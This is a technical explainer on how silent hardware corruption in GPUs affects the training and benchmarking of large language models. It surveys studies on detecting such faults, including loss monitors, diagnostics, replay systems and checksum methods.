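Developers judge a trained model by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Silent corruption can alter the model's weights during training, in which case the score is accurate for the altered weights, or it can occur during the benchmark run and make the score wrong even though the weights are sound. Rerunning the benchmark on healthy machines corrects a bad test run, but a model with altered weights gets the same score again.

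### Fine-tuning on faulty servers

The best evidence on corrupted training comes from the 15 faulty servers. Ma and colleagues used them for pre-training and also for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions and measured its accuracy on separate test questions. They also measured disagreement, the share of test questions that a model from a faulty server and the model from a healthy one answered differently. For comparison, they repeated the healthy run with the training examples in a different order.

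| Task | Healthy accuracy | Healthy, new data order | Faulty servers, lowest to highest | Disagreement from new data order | Highest disagreement, faulty server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.5% | 89.7–90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 38.8% | 34.5–38.6% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 87.9% | 84.2–88.3% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 86.3% | 83.4–87.1% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
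| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.3% | 89.9–90.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 87.6% | 87.1–88.1% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

The table leaves out server 6's runs on CosmosQA and RACE, which both scored 0 per cent. Of the other 88 runs, 28 produced a model that agreed with the healthy one on every test question, including all six runs on server 2 and all six on server 12. The remaining 60 changed some answers but moved accuracy by at most about 4 points, often upwards. On ScienceQA, all nine models that differed from the healthy one scored higher. Since faulty chips don't improve models, the healthy run was probably an unlucky one, and almost any disturbance would have moved its score closer to the typical result. Training with the new data order also raised the ScienceQA score.

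Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption changed answers no more than training on the data in a different order did. That holds for five tasks, but on ScienceQA six of the faulty servers disagreed with the healthy one more than the reordered run did. The comparison uses only one reordered run per task, so the 14.6 per cent baseline could be too low.

These changes did not show up in the training loss. On OpenbookQA, the loss curve on every faulty server was identical to the healthy one, yet ten of the models answered between 14 and 17 per cent of the test questions differently. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants a good model, but it matters more to a researcher who compares two training methods and happens to run one of them on a faulty server, because a difference of 3 points could come from the hardware. Data order alone can also produce a difference of that size, so the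 researcher should already be wary of it.

Server 6 is the exception. Its loss on CosmosQA spiked near the end of training, too late for the model to recover. The loss on Servers 4 and 7 spiked in the middle of their runs, and both still reached 90.3 per cent. Random guessing on a four-choice test scores about 25 per cent, so Server 6's score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers.

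Nothing in the earlier tests suggested that server 6 was dangerous. In its worst-hit type of block, about one number in 600 million was wrong, and its worst gradient noise was 0.4 per cent. Server 11 had one wrong number in 35, yet scored 90.6 per cent on CosmosQA. A collapse to zero would be hard to miss. A smaller spike in the last few steps might lower a model's score by only a few points, which would be much easier to overlook, but none of the 90 runs clearly shows such a case.

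### Faults during the test itself

Inference means running a trained model. The model reads the question, then produces its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. One wrong token can therefore change every token after it.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per question while three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights worked through 13 benchmarks. They flipped either a bit in an activation, which imitates a calculation error and lasts for one pass through the model, or a bit in a weight, which stays wrong until the answer is finished. They repeated each question ten times with the fault in random places. These are average accuracies for the three models when the fault struck as the model produced its first token:

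| Benchmark | No fault | Wrong activation | Wrong weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| ARC (multiple choice) | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | 38.5% | 37.4% |

In a multiple-choice test, the first token is usually the answer, so a wrong activation does the most damage at that token and almost none at later ones. Maths and programming answers run to hundreds of tokens, and a wrong weight affects every one of them. Memory ECC would correct most single flips in stored weights, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the activation column is the better guide to what ECC misses.

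The losses look large because every question had a fault. If the chip made such an error on one question in ten, the loss on BoolQ would be about 0.4 points.

Another experiment suggests that many faults during inference would not be silent. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the inputs of individual GPU instructions while six smaller models, with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights, were running. One flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7 per cent of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6 per cent. Most of the disrupted runs crashed, usually because a flip had corrupted a memory address.

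Silent changes were much rarer. Flips in the lowest bits silently changed the output in under 1 per cent of runs, while flips in the top exponent bit did so in up to 24 per cent. In a separate set of 3,000 single-flip runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent changes. If that is the total for all six models, about 1 per cent of flips silently changed the output, which fits the results by bit position. They counted any changed token as a silent change, so some of these answers would still have been correct.

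Both experiments imitate one-off faults in healthy hardware. *ReaLM* (2025), which also injects errors during inference, leaves out permanent faults because they are relatively easy to detect. But some defective GPUs at ByteDance passed strict stress tests. A permanent defect could also spoil many answers in the same benchmark. To measure that, researchers would have to run an uncorrupted model on a GPU with a known defect, which neither Huang and colleagues nor Chai and colleagues did.

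### How much a score can hide

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score of 80 per cent on 1,000 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. A model whose true accuracy is 80 per cent will therefore score between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent in about 95 tests out of 100, so a 1-point drop from silent corruption cannot be distinguished from this noise. To detect a 1-point difference between two scores with reasonable confidence, each test would need about 12,800 different questions.

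Comparing answers question by question is far more sensitive than comparing overall scores. Suppose a faulty chip turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones, lowering the score from 80 to 78.5. Although the two scores look compatible, the 25 changes are unlikely to be random. If they were, about 12 or 13 would be for the worse, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so 20 is three standard deviations above the expected number.

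This method requires a reliable set of answers from the same weights, which an evaluator can get by rerunning the test on a healthy machine. But if a faulty chip was used to train the model, there is no version trained only on healthy chips to compare it with.

### Why healthy machines disagree too

A changed answer does not prove a fault, because healthy machines can also give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which the AI company sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights. The model was set to always choose the most likely token, so every answer should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on the birthplace of the physicist Richard Feynman, which 992 gave as "Queens,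 New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding, which makes floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first addition, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size determines how the GPU divides up its sums. The number of other users therefore affects the last digits of each result, and occasionally which token scores highest. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running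 language models.

The choice of software can matter even more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on the same type of GPU with six different programs, one question at a time. One model's score on GSM8K ranged from 61.9 to 78.5 per cent, a gap more than three times as large as the biggest average loss in the bit-flip table above. The lowest-scoring program's answers differed from the reference program's 27 per cent of the time. The gaps were similar on a second type of GPU, so they came from the software. Changing the number or generation of GPUs can also change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

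An evaluator who suspects a fault should therefore repeat the test on several machines with the same weights, software, GPU model and batch size. The pattern of results narrows down the cause:

| Result of the repeats | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Answers vary from run to run on every machine | Ordinary nondeterminism |
| Machines agree with each other but not with a different program or GPU model | Rounding or software settings |
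| One machine differs while the others agree | A hardware fault or wrong settings on that machine |
| All machines agree on a surprisingly low score | The weights, or a software bug that all the machines share |

Repeating an evaluation is a much more sensitive test when the software is deterministic, because even one differing token then needs an explanation. But a clean repeat doesn't prove that a machine is sound. If a defective GPU spoils one run in 50, as one did in a training test by Lei and colleagues, three repeats on it will all be correct 94 per cent of the time.

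### Evaluations that missed software faults

Software bugs can degrade a service without a clear signal in its tests. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude complained of worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three causes: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems. In the worst hour, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to one model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

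A later case is better documented. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how three changes in March and April 2026 made its coding tool worse. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which the company released after several weeks of testing showed no drop in the evaluations it ran. When engineers later removed the prompt's instructions line by line and used a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. Another change, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, passed code reviews and automated tests. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like general, inconsistent deterioration.

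A hardware fault would be harder to find than these bugs, because it has no line of code that engineers can remove. It would also affect fewer requests. If one server in 1,000 is faulty and requests are spread evenly, a benchmark of 1,000 questions sends about one question to it. Even if that server answered everything wrongly, the score would fall by only about 0.1 points. Every user whose request went to that server would still get a bad answer.

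### Has it changed a published result?

None of these studies or the companies' accounts of their training runs identifies a published score that silent corruption changed. This is weak evidence that no such score exists, because hardly anyone could find one. An outsider would have to repeat the evaluation with the same weights and software on healthy machines. Pape and colleagues surveyed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that the papers rarely report which program ran the model, so a score that fails to replicate has many possible explanations besides a faulty chip.

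People are also more likely to check scores that look wrong. Engineers will look for a fault if a model scores 0 per cent, and they might do the same after a sudden drop of 10 points. The team that ran the training job on about 32,000 GPUs found some of its corruption this way, when it evaluated the model. A score that is 1 point too low or too high looks normal, so it goes into the paper unchecked.

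Defective chips are common enough that some published evaluations have probably run on one. If each evaluation ran on a single server with eight GPUs, about eight in every 1,000 would use a server with a defective GPU, at Meta's figure of one silent fault per thousand devices. Most of those scores would probably still be right, because many defects rarely cause errors and many errors don't change the answer.

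## Which checks find silent corruption, and what do they miss?

The hardware does not report silent corruption, so software has to find it. Software can look for numbers that seem abnormal, or it can compute something twice and compare the results. Comparing finds far more errors but takes more computing time, so operators usually start by looking for abnormal numbers and repeat computations only when they already suspect a fault.

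### Loss and gradient monitors

Training programs already record the loss and the gradient norm at every step, so an alarm on these numbers adds almost no overhead. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm that goes off when either number rises fivefold or a NaN appears. Software errors can also set it off. Of the four NaN incidents with an identified cause in one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, one came from an error in the training code.

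Missed errors are the bigger problem. Zheng and colleagues changed a random 10 per cent of tensor values (the numbers in the blocks of data that a model works on) by 1 or 10 per cent and compared the run with an unchanged one. At first the loss differed by less than 5 per cent, and the difference became steadily harder to see over the next few thousand steps. Ten per cent is a high error rate, since the worst faulty server that Ma and colleagues tested got only about 3 per cent of its attention outputs wrong. But the injected errors were all moderate in size, and a single huge gradient would have been much more visible.

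Even when the loss reacts to an error, it reacts late. Zheng and colleagues also injected errors at known steps. The loss alarm caught 16 per cent of them and the gradient-norm alarm caught 17 per cent, on average 127 and 109 steps after the error. Some training jobs save a checkpoint every 100 steps, so at least one checkpoint would probably contain the error by then.

Simulations by He showed how a fault can inflate Adam's running averages, and He proposed monitoring those averages instead. The program raises an alarm when they exceed a mathematically derived bound. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, this check caught 33 per cent of injected errors after an average of 25 steps and slowed training by about 1 per cent. Altenbernd and colleagues doubt that one bound can suit language models, because the models' gradients sometimes become extremely large even on healthy hardware.

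Altenbernd and colleagues watch the size of the weight updates. For each group of weights, their program computes the root mean square of the updates and keeps the largest value, R. It then compares the change in R from one step to the next with μ, the average change during warm-up. If ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm since the last step, the program flags the step when

|change in R| > μ / (α √ΔG)

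The sensitivity α was 0.05 in the main tests. At that setting, R must change by 20 times the usual amount to trigger an alarm if the gradient norm has risen by 1, but only by twice the usual amount if the norm has risen by 100. The program also flags any step with an infinite or NaN gradient norm.

After an alarm, the program discards the step and computes it again. In the 10,000-step runs in which injected faults had set training back by thousands of steps, this restored the final loss to the healthy value for all three model sizes. It slowed training by at most about 1 per cent, and there were no false alarms on healthy runs.

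Results on a real defective chip would probably be worse. Altenbernd and colleagues switched the fault off while the program repeated the step, and they acknowledge that the fault could recur in practice. They used a single GPU, so they didn't test what happens when thousands of accelerators combine their gradients. The method also ignores small errors by design, so it would miss the slow drift in the weights that Ma and colleagues saw on servers with a normal loss curve.

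### Offline diagnostics

An operator can also take a machine out of service and run tests with known answers. Chip makers supply programs for this, such as NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) and AMD's ROCm Validation Suite. The cloud provider that supplied Ma and colleagues with faulty servers runs such tests when it installs a server and whenever a customer returns one. The provider's tests include a small language-model training run whose results it compares with stored correct values.

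*Gemini* reports that Google scans idle machines for silent corruption and keeps hot standbys, spare machines that can quickly replace a faulty one. The standbys shorten the interruption but don't help find the fault.

Published figures for how many defective GPUs such tests find differ widely, although all three come from ByteDance:

| Study | Test | Defective devices found |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | NVIDIA's EUD | 70% |
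| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Lei and colleagues | Chip maker's diagnostics | 2 of 8 machines |

Lei and colleagues attribute their low figure mainly to earlier screening. Their eight machines had all passed strict stress tests before entering the training cluster, so the easily found defects were already gone. Suppose a test finds 70 of 100 defective GPUs. If the operator removes those 70, the same test may find hardly any of the remaining 30. A recall figure (the share of defective devices that a test finds) is therefore of little use unless you know which tests the devices had already passed.

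The samples are also small. With 2 of 8, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent, which includes the 30 per cent that Zheng and colleagues found. The result is hard to reconcile with 70 per cent, because diagnostics that caught that share of such machines would find two or fewer out of eight only about once in 90 tries.

Short tests are unreliable for finding rare faults. A test that runs the faulty operation a million times will almost certainly expose a defect that acts once in 10,000 runs, but it has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing one that acts once in 100 million runs, as the rarest defect at ByteDance did.

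Whether a test finds a defect also depends on its input values. Lei and colleagues took a matrix multiplication that had gone wrong on one GPU and scaled its inputs by different factors. The errors appeared only within certain ranges of values, so a test that used only values outside those ranges would miss them however long it ran. This is probably why tools that search for inputs that reveal errors do somewhat better. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, PEPPA-X, one such tool, found 37.5 per cent of defective GPUs, while GPU-Burn, which repeats intensive matrix multiplications, found 20 per cent.

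A full diagnostic run typically takes several hours per GPU, and diagnostics sometimes cause problems. Wan and colleagues once traced a training slowdown to EUD, which had removed a setting that held the GPUs at a fixed clock speed.

Some operators therefore test machines with real training work. After a NaN that the standard tools can't explain, ByteDance has every machine load the same weights and run one training step on the same input. It then removes any machine whose output differs by even one bit. The cloud company Crusoe tells its customers that a clean result from NVIDIA's standard diagnostic doesn't rule out silent corruption. Kambli's *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs* recommends running a small training job two or three times on the suspect server and comparing the loss curves. This will catch only GPUs that fail often.

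### Making training repeatable

The most faithful test of a machine is to repeat the exact work that went wrong. This only helps if healthy hardware gives the same result each time, which training programs don't normally guarantee. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, and Zheng and colleagues list three ways in which that order, or the calculation itself, can change:

- *Operations on one GPU.* Some kernels let thousands of threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. One example is scatter-add, which adds values into chosen positions of a tensor.
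- *The network.* Communication software adapts to the state of the cluster. If a network card fails, the software may choose another pattern for the all-reduce and so add the gradients in a different order.
- *The size of the job.* On fewer GPUs, the training software splits the model differently and picks different kernels. In one test, moving between 64 and 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

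To remove these differences, Zheng and colleagues turned on all the deterministic options in the training software and turned off automatic tuning. They fixed which processor block handles which rows of a matrix, and rewrote some kernels so that additions always happen in the same order. They also fixed the all-reduce pattern and recorded the order of messages between GPUs. Training still uses random choices, such as the order of the data, but the program can reproduce them.

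These settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent, and ByteDance keeps them on during normal training. If it used them only for the replay, the replay would run different kernels from those that failed. Repeatable training cut debugging time by 70 per cent, partly because it helps engineers tell software bugs from hardware faults.

Google checks single training steps by repeating them to see whether the results match. In earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat many steps that might be corrupt. The system described in *Gemini 2.5* repeats suspicious steps immediately and compares checksums from each device to locate the fault. Most of the repeats were false alarms, but there were so few that they added little overhead.

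### Searching a cluster for one faulty GPU

Replaying a job on groups of machines can narrow down a fault that could be anywhere among 10,000 GPUs. Wan and colleagues arrange the machines in a grid and replay the job in groups, first by row and then by column. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the first round might use six groups of four consecutive machines. If machine 13 is faulty, the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second round groups every sixth machine together, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups.

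A grid search requires the defect to act in both rounds, which an intermittent defect may not do. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, only 1.23 per cent of failures reached a grid search, because simpler steps such as restarting resolved most of the others.

Zheng and colleagues built a newer system, SDCHunter, that compares copies of the model directly. After an alarm, it loads a checkpoint and splits the cluster into two halves that train on identical data. Each half contains several copies of the model, with each copy's layers spread over several groups of GPUs. Whenever one group passes activations or gradients to the next, SDCHunter computes a short fingerprint of the numbers. Matching copies in the two halves should have identical fingerprints.

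If two copies disagree, SDCHunter runs the same work on spare healthy machines to decide which is wrong. It then removes the faulty copy's machines, and training resumes from a verified checkpoint. This phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and training is usually running again within an hour.

The second phase runs outside the training job. SDCHunter repeats the problematic step on the suspect machines and a healthy group, this time fingerprinting every intermediate tensor. The first mismatch identifies the kernel and GPU that produced the error. Engineers then replay that work many times to confirm the defect, which also takes less than an hour.

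The detailed comparison has to wait until the search has narrowed because it is so slow:

| Where the program takes fingerprints | Extra running time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | 5.65% |
| After each layer | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| After each kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% |

Close monitoring can also hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring code to two defective GPUs, both made fewer errors, but new NaNs appeared. The researchers think the extra code changed the timing inside the chip. Ma and colleagues suspected a similar effect when frequent checks seemed to make a server fail less often.

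### What does 100 per cent coverage mean?

Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with other checks on real defective GPUs and on injected errors:

| Check | Defective GPUs found | Injected errors found | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server log analysis (HWSentinel) | 17.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPU-Burn | 20% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Loss and gradient norm | 25% | 16% and 17% | 127 and 109 |
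| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | Not reported | Not reported |
| PEPPA-X | 37.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Bounds on optimizer averages (He) | 50% | 33% | 25 |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 |
| Saving and comparing all data | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Saving all the data is a yardstick, not a practical option, because it makes training more than ten times slower.

SDCHunter's score of 100 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. The percentages fit a sample of 40 GPUs (17.5 per cent, for example, is 7 of 40), and SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs in production. If these are the same GPUs, the sample excluded any that it had missed, so SDCHunter would have scored 100 per cent however many it had missed.

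Even if the 40 GPUs were a random sample of all defective ones, a check with a perfect score on them could still miss about 7 per cent of defective GPUs. The 91 per cent score on injected errors is a better guide because the researchers knew where every error was. But they made those errors by changing tensor values in software, and a real defect may be harder to reproduce.

The sample is more informative about the other checks. Loss and gradient alarms caught a quarter of the GPUs known to be faulty. They probably catch a smaller share of all faulty GPUs, because a defective GPU that nobody has found is unlikely to have caused an obvious spike.

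SDCHunter also needs a trigger, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. Most of the incidents that Lei and colleagues found at the same company caused no visible failure, so they would not have triggered a search. Replay can also miss rare faults. If a GPU makes an error in one step out of 10,000, a 100-step replay has about a 1 per cent chance of reproducing it. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one copy of the model is healthy during the replay, and they fall back on known good machines if every copy might be wrong.

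### The checksum test

To find errors that cause no symptoms, a program has to check calculations while training runs. For matrix multiplication there is an old shortcut. Let A and B be two matrices and let 1 stand for a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by 1 adds up each of its rows. Then

(AB)1 = A(B1)

The left side multiplies the matrices and adds up the rows of the result. The right side adds up the rows of B first and multiplies A by that single column. Take

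A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The product AB is [19 22; 43 50], and its rows add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

Both routes give the same result. If a faulty circuit had produced 58 instead of 50, the second row of AB would add up to 101, which wouldn't match the 93 from A(B1). The check takes much less computation than multiplying the full matrices again. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing AB takes about 69 billion multiplications, while A(B1) takes about 17 million.

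The two sides seldom match exactly on a computer because they are calculated in different ways, with different rounding errors. The program therefore needs a tolerance, which is hard to choose because a strict one raises false alarms on healthy chips and a loose one misses real errors.

Ma and colleagues tried the test on their faulty servers with a standard tolerance formula, which assumes that the length of each sum times the number format's rounding error is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, this figure is about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16. In BF16 the test raised false alarms on healthy servers, so the researchers ran the experiment in FP32. Even then, it flagged errors frequently on only one server, number 14.

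Ma and colleagues suggest three explanations. First, many errors may have been too small to distinguish from rounding error. On server 10, for example, about 0.5 per cent of the attention outputs were wrong, and they estimate that even the worst of these errors would change a row's sum by a factor of only about five, which the formula tolerates. Second, the extra checking may have made the chips less busy and so less likely to fail. Third, the errors may have arisen outside matrix multiplication. They conclude that repeating calculations might be the only reliable method.

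### How ByteDance made the checksum useful

Lei and colleagues got much better results from the same identity in a monitoring system called Aegis. Their main change was to add up the GPU's FP32 running totals before the GPU rounds them to BF16, which removes most of the noise.

To measure the difference, Lei and colleagues injected errors of known size. In this table, an error of size 1 equals the typical mismatch that rounding causes in the FP32 version of the check:

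| Size of error | Found with FP32 sums | Found with BF16 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% |
| 1 | 98% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

BF16 sums didn't locate a single real incident in production.

The second change was to treat a mismatch only as a reason for suspicion. Aegis saves the row with the largest discrepancy, recomputes it when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data, and compares the two results bit by bit. Healthy hardware gives the same bits again, so rounding can't cause a confirmed alarm. Aegis can therefore use a much stricter tolerance than a worst-case formula would give. It doubles the tolerance after a suspicious result and lowers it again after a period without one.

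Attention has a similar shortcut. In the backward pass, the program multiplies the gradient of the attention output by the softmax proportions to get the gradient of the values (the vectors that attention mixes together). The proportions add up to 1 for every token, so the two gradients must have the same column sums. Common attention software recomputes the proportions at this point from new scores and a scaling factor saved in the forward pass. An error in either pass can make the recomputed proportions add up to something other than 1, so comparing the column sums can detect errors in several calculations and takes little compute.

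### Comparing a calculation with itself

Aegis found most incidents with a simpler method, the same one that exposed the one-bit memory error. It compares fingerprints of activations that training already computes twice. When a chain of operations runs twice, Aegis needs to compare only the last output, because an error earlier in the chain normally carries through to the end.

This method needs no tolerance and works for any repeatable operation, including normalisation, where the checksum identity doesn't apply. It found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and a related statistical warning found the other six. These counts understate what checksums can do, because ByteDance ran them on only a small sample of calculations to save time.

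The statistical warning compares the checksum mismatch on each GPU with those on GPUs doing the same job in other copies of the model. It goes off when a GPU's mismatch is vastly larger, for example a million times the 90th percentile. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with a reproducible fault. Six came from one GPU that engineers suspected but could not prove was faulty. Three came from different GPUs during warm-up, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms.

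Aegis slowed training by up to 2.6 per cent in tests on as many as 1,024 GPUs when it used checksums on every matrix multiplication. Sampling reduced the slowdown to 0.86 per cent in production. Over a 90-day run, that is still about 19 hours of the whole cluster's time, whereas SDCHunter needs about an hour per alarm. However, Aegis finds errors that cause no alarm.

Lei and colleagues looked for errors that Aegis had missed by investigating crashes and NaNs and by periodically repeating whole training tasks. They found only one, on the GPU whose errors lay outside the model's main layers, where Aegis had no checks. They note that rare errors could have escaped all of these methods, so Aegis may have missed more. Aegis also identified all eight of the machines tested with the chip maker's diagnostics, which found only two, but no single Aegis method caught all eight. Those machines had already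 shown silent corruption in production, so this result has some of the same weakness as SDCHunter's 100 per cent.

### Shadow replicas

Ma and colleagues propose a check that covers the whole training step, including operations that have no checksum. The operator adds one extra copy of the model, a shadow replica. At each step, the shadow replica processes the same text as one of the regular replicas, selected for that step, and compares their gradients. On healthy, repeatable hardware the two gradients are identical. Ma and colleagues did not test the idea.

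In a larger run, a shadow adds proportionally less hardware but checks each replica less often. With 1,000 replicas, it adds 0.1 per cent more hardware and checks each replica once in 1,000 steps on average. If a defect spoils one step in 100, the shadow will check the faulty replica during a bad step about once in 100,000 steps. If the defect spoils one step in 10,000 instead, the average wait is ten million steps, or 100 times the 100,000-step schedule that Ma and colleagues used in their experiments. More shadows would shorten the wait in proportion.

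The most extreme check is to run every calculation twice, which engineers call dual modular redundancy. In its basic form, this roughly doubles the cost of training. Xia and colleagues cite a recent system, *SpareTrain*, that aims to do it at low cost.
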